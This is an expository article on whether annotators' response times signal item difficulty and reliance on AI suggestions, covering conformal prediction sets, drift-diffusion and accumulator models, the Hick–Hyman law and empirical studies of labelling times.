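# Human response time as a signal of task difficulty and of reliance on AI suggestions in annotation experiments

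## What an annotation experiment with AI suggestions measures

Annotation is the work of labeling images, texts or other items, for example by marking that a photograph shows a candle or that a comment expresses gratitude. Developers use the labels to train and check machine-learning models. People do this work slowly and for pay, and showing them a model's guess might help. An annotation experiment tests whether it does by having people label items with and without AI suggestions and recording each answer and how long it took.

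The second quantity, response time, is the time from when an item appears to when the person's answer is recorded. It takes almost no effort to collect. A slow answer might mean that the item was hard, and a fast one might mean that the person accepted the suggestion without checking it. Whether either interpretation is right depends on what the measured time includes.

### One trial from start to finish

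*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that is a good example of such an experiment. In one task, participants chose the emotion that best fit a Reddit comment shown at the top of the screen. Participants who got AI help also saw a line below the comment headed "AI Suggestions". In one example, this line gave a 92% probability that the answer was Admiration, Approval or Optimism. All ten permitted labels were listed below, each with a number. Timing stopped when the participant entered a number, and the correct answer, Optimism in this example, appeared only afterwards. There was no time limit, but a flat fee gave participants a reason to finish quickly, and a bonus for correct answers gave them a reason not to rush.

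Deciding is only one part of the measured response time. The participant also has to see or read the item, read the suggestion, find the chosen label in the list and press the key. Models of decision time treat perception and the key press as "non-decision time", but reading a suggestion and searching a list of labels don't fit neatly into either decision or non-decision time.

Some of these parts also vary for reasons that have little to do with how hard the item is to label. In another of the trial's tasks, participants named the type of entity highlighted in a Wikipedia sentence of up to 60 words, and they had twenty labels to search instead of ten. In a third task, a photograph of a household object stayed on screen for 0.22 seconds, so participants did everything after that from memory.

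A suggestion can change several parts of the response time at once, and in opposite directions. It adds text to read, but it may also shorten the search. The emotion screen repeats each suggested label's number, so someone who agrees with "9. Optimism" can press 9 without looking at the full list. Before the trial, Cresswell and colleagues thought suggestions could make deciding faster or slower, since a shortlist narrows the options but is also one more thing to process. If a suggestion added 1.5 seconds of reading and saved 1.5 seconds of searching (invented numbers), the recorded time would not change, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that nobody looked at the suggestion.

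Annotation experiments with AI suggestions need a control group of participants who label the items without suggestions. If participants are randomly assigned to groups, the difference in average response time estimates the total effect of showing suggestions, including the time spent reading them. It does not identify which part of the response time changed.

### Adopting a suggestion and relying on it

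Cresswell and colleagues also use the answers themselves to measure reliance. They report an adoption rate, the share of answers that fall inside the suggested set of labels. In their three tasks, participants who saw sets of varying size had adoption rates of 95%, 92% and 99%. They had been told on screen that the sets would contain the right answer 94%, 92% and 98% of the time. Participants who always saw three labels had adoption rates of 97%, 94% and 99%. Cresswell and colleagues describe this as higher reliance than expected, and suggest that sets of varying size may better convey when to trust them.

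Adoption rates can't support that conclusion. If the sets contain the right answer 92% of the time, a participant who never reads the suggestions and gets every emotion right will have an adoption rate of 92%, the same as the rate stated on screen, without any influence from the AI. Real participants make mistakes, but some of their wrong answers are also in the set, and a set of three labels includes more of them than a set of one. Higher coverage could also explain part of the gap, since the three-label sets for the emotion task contained the right answer for 94.4% of the test items, somewhat more than the stated 92%.

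Reliance means letting the AI's suggestion determine or change one's answer. To detect it, a researcher needs an estimate of what the person would have answered without the suggestion. The control group provides part of this, because the researcher can check whether each unaided answer falls inside the set that the aided group would have seen for that item. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of unaided answers and 95% of aided answers fall inside the set. The suggestions then moved a net of about 15 in every 100 answers into the set. The researcher can't identify which answers moved, and so can't check whether they were fast or slow.

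To see reliance in a single answer, researchers usually ask twice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had participants answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then keep or revise their answer. Their reason was the one above: agreement with the AI may be mere overlap. They leave out every case in which the first answer already matches the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the same restriction into a formula:

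γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H]

Here y^H is the person's own answer, y^AI is the AI's answer, and a is the final choice. The reliance level γ is the probability that the final choice matches the AI's answer, given that the person's own answer differed from it. γ is undefined when the two answers agree. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) follow the same rule in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a study of 46 people classifying diseases.

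For a single suggested label, there are five ways to end up on it. All of them count as adoption.

| Person's first answer | Suggested label | Does the final answer show reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The same | Cannot tell |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | Cannot tell |
| Wrong | Correct | Yes, and it helped |
| Correct | Wrong | Yes, and it hurt |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | Yes, with no change in accuracy |

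The last row is easy to miss. Schemmer and colleagues sort answers only into right and wrong, and treat two wrong answers as a match. With ten labels available, two wrong answers can be different labels.

Overreliance, in its plain sense, is accepting a wrong suggestion. Researchers disagree about whether the second row of the table counts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two main conventions, each used in ten studies. The older one counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake alone. The newer one, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues, counts only switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Two studies can therefore report very different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour.

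Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by whether each accepted suggestion turned out right. If the AI is right in 80% of disagreements and the person can't tell which, the best policy is to follow it every time, even though that means accepting a wrong suggestion in one disagreement out of five. They would call someone overreliant only for following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. The objection is fair, and some of what the plain definition counts as "overreliance" is sensible behaviour. Researchers still use that definition mostly because they can apply it to any answer whose correct label is known.

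When participants answer once before and once after seeing a suggestion, the second response time measures how long they take to reconsider, because they have already read the item and settled on an answer. Showing the suggestion together with the item, as Cresswell and colleagues did, gives a natural response time for assisted labelling but no first answer to compare with. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used the two-step design, and only four, some of which used both designs, showed the advice with the item.

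### How a model produces a set of suggestions

The suggestions in the 2024 trial were prediction sets, which are lists of labels that a model offers as possible answers for one item. The simplest kind is the top-k set, which always contains the model's k most likely labels, however confident the model is. The trial used k = 3. The share of items whose set contains the correct label is called coverage. For the household photographs, the model's top guess was right 83.3% of the time, and the top-3 sets had 95.0% coverage. With top-k sets, a researcher learns the coverage afterwards, by counting.

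In conformal prediction, the researcher instead picks the coverage first, and the size of the set varies from item to item. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard method. It needs a trained model that assigns a probability to every label, plus n labelled items, called calibration items, that the model did not see in training.

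1. For each calibration item, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. Choose α, the share of misses to tolerate. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the cutoff. (The brackets mean "round up".)
3. For a new item, compute 1 minus the probability of each possible label, and put into the set every label whose score does not exceed the cutoff.

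For example, nine calibration items might have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85. With α = 0.2, the target is 80% coverage. Since (9+1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60. The set includes a label if 1 minus its probability is at most 0.60, so the model must give the label a probability of at least 0.40. An image with 0.95 on one label gets a singleton, a set of one label. An image with 0.45 on one label and 0.42 on another gets both. An image with 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 on three labels gets an empty set, which this simple version of the rule allows.

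A higher coverage target raises the cutoff. With α = 0.1, the cutoff is the ninth score, 0.85, so the set includes any label with a probability of at least 0.15. The third image's set grows from no labels to three. With α = 0.05, the cutoff would be the tenth-smallest score, but there are only nine, so the set has to include every label to meet the 95% target.

This works even with a poor model, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses ranks to explain why. Suppose the score for the new item's true label is ranked together with the nine calibration scores. If the new item comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. In eight of them, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the set includes the true label. The model's probabilities don't need to be accurate for this to hold. If they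 are mostly noise, the sets still reach their coverage, but their size no longer reflects how hard the item is.

The sets in the 2024 trial came from a more elaborate score called RAPS, which also uses the probabilities of the labels ranked above a given one and penalizes long sets. Cresswell and colleagues chose α to equal the miss rate of their three-label sets on the calibration data, so that both kinds of set had the same target coverage but differed in size.

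### What coverage does and does not promise

The guarantee holds on average over items. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the sets always contain the right answer for A and never for B. Coverage is 90%, which meets the guarantee, but the sets are useless to anyone in group B. They add that the simple score used above tends to cover hard groups of items too little and easy ones too much. This is a problem because annotators most need help with the hard items.

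The coverage guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With any particular nine items, the long-run coverage could be far from 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates's formula gives a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in the worked example, so coverage of 68% or 92% would not be unusual. With 1,000 calibration items and a 90% target, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%.

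Reading the figure as the chance that the set on the screen contains the right answer is therefore a common mistake. Hullman and colleagues find it in applied papers, and Bellotti and Zhao (2025) word an example this way in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, where a named patient has one of two diseases "with 95% probability". The emotion screen in the 2024 trial similarly attached 92% to three particular labels. Cresswell and colleagues themselves caution that the guarantee may not extend to items with large sets. The figure could be too high or too low for a given comment, so taking it at face value may have affected how long a participant spent checking.

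Singletons are the most convenient output because they leave the annotator one label to check, and *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) introduces a score designed to produce more of them at the same overall coverage. But 90% coverage overall does not mean that singletons are right 90% of the time. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows that in tasks with two labels, the error rate among singletons can differ from α, because a set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong. If α is 0.1, half the items get both labels and no set is empty, then all the misses fall on the other half, and one singleton in five is wrong.

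## Why harder items take longer to answer

A model's uncertainty gives one estimate of how hard an item is to label, and a person's response time may give another, because people usually take longer over items they find hard. Psychologists explain this with models in which a person collects evidence until they have enough to answer. A hard item supplies weak evidence, so collecting enough takes longer. But someone who wants a lot of evidence before answering will be slow even on an easy item.

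### The drift-diffusion model

Ratcliff (1978) developed the drift-diffusion model in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* to explain how people decide whether they have seen an item before. The better the item matches something in memory, the faster the evidence for "yes" builds up. Researchers have since applied the model to many other quick choices between two answers.

Suppose someone has to say whether a blurry photograph shows a candle or a flashlight. A running total of the evidence starts at zero. Each moment of looking adds a little to the total if what the person sees favours "candle" and subtracts a little if it favours "flashlight". If the photograph shows a candle, the total rises at an average speed v, called the drift rate, with random fluctuations. The person answers "candle" when the total reaches +a and "flashlight" when it reaches −a, where a is the decision threshold. A sharper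 photograph would have a higher v. Because of the fluctuations, the same photograph can take different amounts of time to classify on different occasions, and the total sometimes reaches the wrong threshold.

*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, traces the idea of adding up evidence until it reaches a limit to a statistical test that Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War. A statistician deciding between two hypotheses takes one observation at a time, divides its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. An observation twice as likely under "candle" adds ln 2, or 0.69, and one twice as likely under "flashlight" subtracts 0.69. The statistician stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower limit. No other method with the same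 error rates needs fewer observations on average. If the observations become very small and very frequent, the test becomes the drift-diffusion model.

Bogacz and colleagues also give formulas for accuracy and mean decision time. With one unit of noise and a start halfway between the thresholds, they are:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The full response time also includes the non-decision time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the same formulas to estimate how strongly people prefer one option to another.

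For an easy item with v = 2 and a person with a = 1, av is 2. Accuracy is then 1/(1 + 0.018), or 98%, and the mean decision time is half of 0.964, or 0.48 seconds. The table compares this with a harder item and with a more cautious person.

| Case | Threshold a | Drift rate v | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy item | 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| Hard item, same person | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
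| Easy item, more cautious person | 1.5 | 2 | 99.8% | 0.75 s |

Difficulty and caution both slow answers, but difficulty lowers accuracy while caution raises it. A cautious person with a threshold of 1.85 would take 0.92 seconds to answer the easy item, the same time as the person with the hard item. The cautious person would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 73% for the other person. An analyst who had only the response times could not tell the two cases apart.

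The formulas also imply that decision time is a poor measure of difficulty among the hardest items. When v is zero, the photograph gives no usable evidence and the person is guessing. Mean decision time is then a², or 1 second for a person with a = 1. Compared with the hard item in the table, accuracy falls from 73% to 50%, but the average decision takes only 0.08 seconds longer.

### Telling a hard item from a cautious person

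Raising the threshold makes answers slower but more accurate, because random errors in the evidence have more time to cancel out. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. Bogacz and colleagues warn that it can mislead experimenters, since a change meant to make a task harder may instead change how much evidence people want before they answer.

In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) tested whether the two causes produce different patterns in the data. Fifteen students watched dots on a screen and judged whether the overall motion was left or right. Between 5% and 50% of the dots moved together, and the rest jumped around at random. As the task got harder, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, and mean response time rose from about 0.55 to 0.66 seconds. The model fitted the data from all six difficulty levels with only the drift rate varying between them.

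In a second experiment, 14 students did a similar task with instructions to be fast in some blocks and accurate in others. The instructions changed the median response time by 0.12 to 0.20 seconds and accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. This time the model required a different threshold for each instruction but not different drift rates.

The spread of response times also helps distinguish difficulty from caution. In the first experiment, difficulty slowed the fastest tenth of responses by less than 0.04 seconds and the slowest tenth by as much as 0.3 seconds. Greater caution slows the fast responses more noticeably, because even evidence that happens to accumulate quickly must reach a higher threshold. An analyst needs the spread because the model has three unknowns (drift rate, threshold and non-decision time), and accuracy and mean time are only two numbers.

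Non-decision time is also a large part of the total. In Ratcliff and McKoon's first experiment, the fitted non-decision time was 0.42 seconds, between about 63% and 76% of the average response time, even though students only had to watch dots and press one of two keys. Reading a comment takes far longer. If reading and key-pressing took 3 seconds (an invented number), the easy and hard items in the table would take 3.48 and 3.92 seconds. The decision would take almost twice as long for the hard item, but the recorded time would be only 13% longer.

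Accuracy is less useful for comparing people on easy items. In *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) had three people classify patches of pixels as bright or dark, about 8,000 times each. Stressing accuracy instead of speed more than doubled their response times but made them only slightly more accurate. A typical annotation experiment has far fewer answers per person. On 50 easy items, the first person in the table would make about one mistake and the cautious person probably none. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

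Response times are easier to compare across items if the items come in random order. Ratcliff pointed out that people can't adjust their thresholds to an item's difficulty if they don't know how hard it is before they start to judge it. Differences between one person's times should then mostly reflect the items. Prediction sets weaken this argument because a person who sees a set of seven labels can infer that the item was hard for the model, and may be more careful. The extra time would then come partly from the item's difficulty and partly from the added care.

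### Why wrong answers can be slow or fast

In the simplest version of the model, right and wrong answers to the same item take equally long on average. This is rare in real data, partly because analysts pool items of different difficulty. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate this with two drift rates. At the higher rate, answers take 0.4 seconds and 5% are wrong; at the lower rate, they take 0.6 seconds and 20% are wrong. If each rate accounts for half the answers, the wrong answers average 0.56 seconds and the right ones 0.49. Slow answers are therefore wrong more often, even though taking longer did not make anyone less accurate.

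Rushing can reverse the pattern. When Ratcliff and Rouder stressed speed, mistakes were faster than correct answers. On the easiest patches, one participant took 0.331 seconds when right and 0.265 when wrong. The usual explanation is that the evidence doesn't always start halfway between the thresholds. If the thresholds are close together, starting slightly nearer the wrong one can trigger a quick mistake. So annotators who hurry may make fast mistakes on easy items, rather than the slow mistakes on hard items that careful annotators make.

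### More than two labels

The drift-diffusion model covers only two answers, but the emotion task in the 2024 trial had ten. Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, proposed a variant for any number of answers, the linear ballistic accumulator. Each answer has its own running total, or accumulator. It starts at a random level and rises in a straight line, at a speed that varies randomly from one trial to the next. The person gives the answer whose accumulator reaches the threshold first. The time an accumulator needs is

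(threshold − starting level) / speed

and the response time is the shortest of these times plus non-decision time.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and a comment could express Optimism, Approval or Admiration. The starting levels are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the speeds are 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5 per second. The three accumulators would reach the threshold after 0.5, 1.0 and 1.4 seconds, so the person answers "Optimism" after half a second of deciding. If the comment is sarcastic and the speed for Optimism drops to 0.7, that accumulator needs 1.14 seconds. The accumulator for Approval now reaches the threshold first, so the person wrongly answers "Approval" after 1.0 second.

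In this model, evidence for one label does not count against the others, and evidence builds up without random fluctuations during a decision. These are strong simplifications, but Brown and Heathcote fitted the model to five earlier experiments, including one with ten possible answers. Other researchers, including van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, have used it to study advice-taking.

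The model also suggests why longer lists take more time. With more accumulators running, there is a greater chance that a wrong one will finish early. To stay equally accurate, a person has to raise the threshold, which makes every decision take longer.

### The Hick–Hyman law

Psychologists had measured the effect of the number of options long before. In 1952 William Hick published an experiment with ten lamps and ten keys, one for each finger. Every five seconds a random lamp lit up, and the participant pressed the matching key. Hick found that response time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps in use. Ray Hyman extended the result a year later by making some lamps likelier than others. For n equally likely options, the Hick–Hyman law is usually written as

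response time = c + b · log₂ n

where c is a fixed time, b is the time per bit, and log₂ n is the number of bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options, so each doubling of the options adds one bit. A list of 20 labels has 4.32 bits, a list of three has 1.58, and a single option has none.

In *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, a review for designers of computer interfaces, Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020) estimate that response time in Hick's experiment rose by about 0.2 seconds per bit of information. At that rate, cutting 20 options to three would save 0.55 seconds, and cutting them to one would save 0.86.

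But prediction sets like those in the 2024 trial don't remove the other options. Hyman's version of the law can account for this by using the average uncertainty, Σ p · log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each option. Suppose a three-label set has 95% coverage, its labels are equally likely, and the other 17 labels share the remaining 5%. The uncertainty is then 2.0 bits instead of 1.58. For a singleton that is right 95% of the time, it is 0.5 bits instead of zero. The savings shrink to about 0.46 and 0.76 seconds, respectively. Reading three extra words at four words per second would take 0.75 seconds, more than the three-label set saves.

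Even these numbers are doubtful for annotation, because the law comes from practised people making very simple responses. Hick completed more than 8,000 practice trials before the first experiment. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which two months of practice reduced the time per bit from 0.073 to 0.023 seconds. The time per bit also depends on how naturally the response fits the signal. When people rested their fingers on vibrators and pressed whichever one buzzed, the number of options made almost no difference. The law holds best between 1 and 4 bits, and a list of 20 labels is slightly outside that range.

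A more basic difference is that people in Hick's experiment could easily see which lamp was on, while an annotator may struggle to decide what a comment expresses and then has to find the label in a list. Liu and colleagues argue that designers should study visual search and decision-making directly instead of applying Hick's law to both. If the correct label is equally likely to be anywhere in an unfamiliar list, a person reading from the top reads an average of 10.5 labels to find it in a list of 20, and two in a list of three. Search time therefore grows linearly with the length of the list, much faster than its logarithm. A practised annotator who knows where each label is may hardly search at all.

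The law is also a poor argument for splitting a long list into categories, although designers often use it that way. Choosing one of four categories and then one of five labels still involves 4.32 bits, and it incurs the fixed time c twice. Categories may help for other reasons, such as making an unfamiliar list easier to search.

### Separating slow items from slow people

None of these models is convenient for a data set in which hundreds of people each label a few dozen items. Wim van der Linden, who studies educational testing, proposed a simpler one in 2006, the lognormal response-time model:

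ln T = β − τ + ε

Here T is one person's response time on one item, and ln is the natural logarithm. The item's time demand is β, the person's speed is τ, and ε is normally distributed random error. The model describes the times directly, with no assumption about how evidence builds up.

Logarithms suit response times because the times can't be negative and usually include a few very long ones. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. A person who works half as fast as average takes twice as long on every item, whether it normally takes 4 seconds or 40, and doubling a time always adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm.

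Suppose Ana takes 4 seconds on item 1 and 8 seconds on item 2, while Ben takes 8 and 16. An 8-second answer could come from a fast person on a demanding item or a slow person on an undemanding one. But both people took twice as long on item 2, and Ben took twice as long as Ana on both items. The model would estimate a factor of two between the items and another between the people.

This only works if the people and items overlap. If Ana had labelled only item 1 and Ben only item 2, the analyst would have two times, 4 and 16 seconds, and could not tell how much of the difference came from the item. Giving each item to several people, and each person several items, lets the analyst separate the two effects. The speeds and demands are still relative, because adding 1 to every β and every τ would leave all the predicted times unchanged, so analysts usually set the average speed to zero.

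Actual response times vary around the prediction. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.3, about two-thirds of the answers with a typical time of 8 seconds will take between 5.9 and 10.8 seconds. A single slow answer is therefore weak evidence of an item's difficulty, but averaging over many people can give a much better estimate.

An item can take a long time to answer without being difficult. A long comment with an obvious emotion, for example, can have a high β and almost no wrong answers. τ combines everything that makes a person fast, including reading speed, skill and a low threshold. The model does not include whether answers are correct, so an analyst has to check accuracy separately to tell whether a fast person is skilled or careless.

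### Where the models fit badly

Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the drift-diffusion model only for single-stage decisions with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Ratcliff and Rouder allow that it may work somewhat beyond one second, but think much longer decisions probably involve several attempts, in which a person fails to settle on an answer and tries again. Much annotation takes this long. An annotator may read a sentence, consider two labels, reread the sentence and then check the list.

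In such a task, evidence doesn't arrive at a steady rate. The word that determines a comment's meaning may come at the end, so the annotator has little evidence until then. A suggestion can also change the evidence partway through if the annotator reads it after forming a first impression. Brown and Heathcote accept that their model may need a drift rate that changes during a decision when the information changes.

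Analysts often treat non-decision time as constant for pictures, but Sawarni and colleagues note that it may depend on the text in language tasks. If longer comments take longer to read, an analyst who uses a model with a constant non-decision time will attribute the extra seconds to weak evidence and conclude that long comments are harder than they are.

The lognormal model suits slow tasks better because it doesn't assume that each response is a single quick decision. But it assumes that a person works at a constant speed, so it fits badly if annotators get faster with practice or slow down as they tire. It can also fail when people switch between two ways of working. For example, an annotator might accept some suggestions at a glance and check others carefully, producing one cluster of times around 2 seconds and another around 12. The model would put this person's typical time at about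 5 seconds, even though few of their responses may take close to that.

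## How well labelling times track item difficulty

If harder items take longer to answer, response times should correlate with other signs of difficulty, such as disagreement between annotators or a model's uncertainty. Researchers have usually found a weak correlation in data from people who worked without AI suggestions. Its strength depends on what the recorded time includes and how many people labelled each item.

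### Items that divide annotators

In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) analysed 2,100 scoring decisions from Khan Academy, an education non-profit. For each decision, three expert raters read a student's conversation with a chatbot about a maths problem and judged whether the student had shown a particular piece of understanding. The raters agreed unanimously on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on the other 213.

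The raters' median times ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds, and the longest recorded time was over 24 hours. Burleigh capped each rater's longest times, expressed each time relative to that rater's average, and took the median of the three results. Split decisions took 0.93 standard deviations longer than unanimous ones, a large gap by the usual conventions, but the correlation between time and disagreement was only 0.32.

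The correlation is low partly because only one decision in ten was a split. With equal numbers of split and unanimous decisions, a gap of 0.93 would give a correlation of about 0.42. But splits are rare in practice too, which limits how well an analyst can find them from slow answers. If times followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 31% of the slowest tenth of decisions would be splits. That is three times the overall rate, but most of the slow decisions would still be unanimous.

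Three raters also give a crude measure of disagreement. If each rater had an 80% chance of answering "yes" to an ambiguous case, the case would still count as unanimous 52% of the time.

The CIFAR-10H data set has far more answers per item. About 50 people sorted each of its 10,000 small photographs into one of ten categories, such as automobile, deer or horse. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) used its 514,200 timed trials in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone chooses the same label and rises as the answers spread out. The rank correlation between a photograph's median response time and its entropy was 0.565.

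Averaging over more people removes more of the noise, so these results don't mean that time tracks difficulty better for photographs than for conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that two people's times on the same items correlate at 0.1. The average of three people's times would then correlate at about 0.5 with the average for an unlimited number of people, and the average of 50 people's times would correlate with it at about 0.92. Most annotation projects have closer to three labels per item than 50.

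### Items that are hard for a model

Burleigh also had three small language models score the same conversations and report their confidence. Raters took longer on decisions where the models were less confident. The rank correlation between confidence and time was −0.43 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.27 for GPT-5.4-nano and −0.18 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gave only three different confidence values throughout the experiment. Burleigh warns that the correlation may not reflect ambiguity, because a long conversation could both lower a model's confidence and take a person longer to read.

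In active learning, developers reduce the number of labels they need by asking people only about the items on which a model is least certain, but those items can take longer to label. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024), in *dopanim*, tested this method on photographs of animals that are easy to confuse. The images it selected took people almost a second longer on average than randomly selected ones, so a developer who counts only labels will overestimate the time saved. Some of the extra time may come from the interface, because annotators set a slider for each species they thought possible and so had more sliders to move when they were unsure.

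Butkus and colleagues instead compared people's times with how much a model's answer for each image depended on later rounds of processing. Their neural network ran the same five rounds on every image and combined the five predictions into one answer, giving some rounds more weight than others. Training rewarded correct labels and penalised reliance on later rounds, so the network came to rely on later rounds more for some images than for others. The researchers never trained it on human times. They defined its processing time for an image as the average round number, weighted by how much each round counted towards the answer. This processing time, averaged over 100 trained copies of the network, had a rank correlation of 0.299 with people's median response time.

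Most of this correlation remained when Butkus and colleagues controlled for disagreement between people, though it fell to 0.258. Among the 3,565 photographs that everyone labelled the same way, it was still 0.213. So response times contain some information that the labels don't. For example, everyone might recognise a horse in an odd pose but take a moment to do so.

For the 60% of photographs with a median time below 1.5 seconds, the correlation fell to 0.150, so the network's processing time explained only about 2% of the variation in the ranking of human times. Correlations tend to weaken when the range of times is narrow. Participants also had to find the right label among ten arranged around the photograph and click on it, which Butkus and colleagues think added about a second. That would leave little of a 1.3-second response for the decision itself.

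The network's processing time is also a rather insensitive measure of difficulty. When the researchers covered a fifth of each image, the network's accuracy fell from 87% to 68%, but its average processing time rose only from 2.73 to 2.87 rounds. A weak correlation with this measure therefore doesn't show that human times are uninformative.

### Time as the definition of difficulty

In *How hard can it be?*, Ionescu, Alexe and colleagues (2017) had already used response time to define difficulty. They asked crowdworkers whether each of 11,540 photographs contained a particular kind of object, such as a cat. A worker read the question, pressed a button to see the photograph, and pressed another after reaching a decision. The photograph then disappeared and the worker answered yes or no. The response time measures the decision more directly than in CIFAR-10H, because it includes no search through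 a list of labels.

To check that the times were consistent, the researchers compared each of 58 workers' times on 56 photographs with the group average. The mean correlation, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.56, ranging from 0.18 to 0.82. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of photographs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a typical worker agreed with the average on about 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for random ordering. For bell-shaped data, a τ of 0.56 corresponds to a Spearman rank correlation (the kind used for CIFAR-10H) of about 0.76.

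People were slow on the same photographs, but those are not necessarily the photographs that people get wrong. Ionescu and colleagues kept only workers who were right more than 90% of the time, and they raised the difficulty scores of photographs that had received wrong answers. Photographs tended to take longer if they contained more objects, more kinds of object or smaller objects, which give a person more to search through.

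In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) scored each tweet by adding up three signs of difficulty: how much annotators agreed, how certain a simple classifier was, and how short the median labelling time was. Such a score may be useful for choosing training data, but it can't be used to test whether labelling time tracks difficulty, because it already includes labelling time.

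### When times don't follow disagreement

Räbiger and colleagues note that people's labelling times drop rapidly at first and then level off. This happened on a larger scale when three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* that the median gap between consecutive submitted labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth main batch. But the gaps were nearly identical whether all three students agreed on a tweet, two agreed, or all three differed.

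The gap between submissions is a poorer measure than response time because it includes loading the next tweet, checking a phone and taking a lunch break, as well as reading and deciding. Medians limit the influence of long breaks, but short pauses still add noise and can hide small differences between tweets.

Pooling the batches could also hide a difference, because the students agreed less as they got faster. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Disputed tweets therefore came disproportionately from the later, faster batches. The invented numbers in this table show how that can hide a difference.

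| Batch | Agreed tweets | Disputed tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 tweets, 18 s each | 10 tweets, 22 s each |
| Late | 60 tweets, 8 s each | 40 tweets, 12 s each |
| Both together | 14 s on average | 14 s on average |

Disputed tweets take 4 seconds longer to label in both batches, but the difference disappears when the analyst combines the batches. The analyst could avoid this by comparing tweets only within a batch, or only with others that the same student labelled at around the same time.

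Another possibility is that disagreement in this corpus had little to do with how hard the tweets were. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Tweet length made almost no difference. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to tiredness and scheduling, and two of the students increasingly gave long runs of the same label. Disagreements caused by inattention need not come with slow answers.

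The speed-up doesn't seem to explain the decline. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off.

### Hard items and slow people

"Slower answers are less accurate" can be true of items and false of people. Suppose that a quick annotator and a careful one each label many easy and many hard items, with these invented results:

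| Annotator | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 4 s, 95% right | 8 s, 75% right |
| Careful | 8 s, 98% right | 16 s, 85% right |

Both annotators are slower and less accurate on the hard items, but the slower annotator is more accurate on both kinds of item. An 8-second answer has a 75% chance of being right if it comes from the quick annotator and a 98% chance if it comes from the careful one. If the second annotator were slow because of inexperience instead of care, the accuracy figures might be 85% and 60%. The slower annotator would then be the less accurate one, but both annotators would still be slower and less accurate on the hard items.

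In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) estimated both relationships. They gave 780 employed adults in Türkiye 24 workplace problems, such as choosing a supplier. Participants made a first decision, saw an AI recommendation that was wrong in half the problems, and then made a final decision. The researchers analysed the times with the lognormal model, which separates the time a problem requires from the speed of the person solving it.

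Harder problems took longer (the slope between difficulty and time demand was 0.646, 95% CI 0.448 to 0.844). However, faster participants tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.249 between speed and accuracy. After adjustment for the problems, the fastest quarter of participants got 54% of their decisions right, compared with 45% for everyone else. Within the same people and problems, correct answers were about 5.8% faster than wrong ones. Answers took an average of 36 seconds after participants had seen the advice, so the difference was about two seconds.

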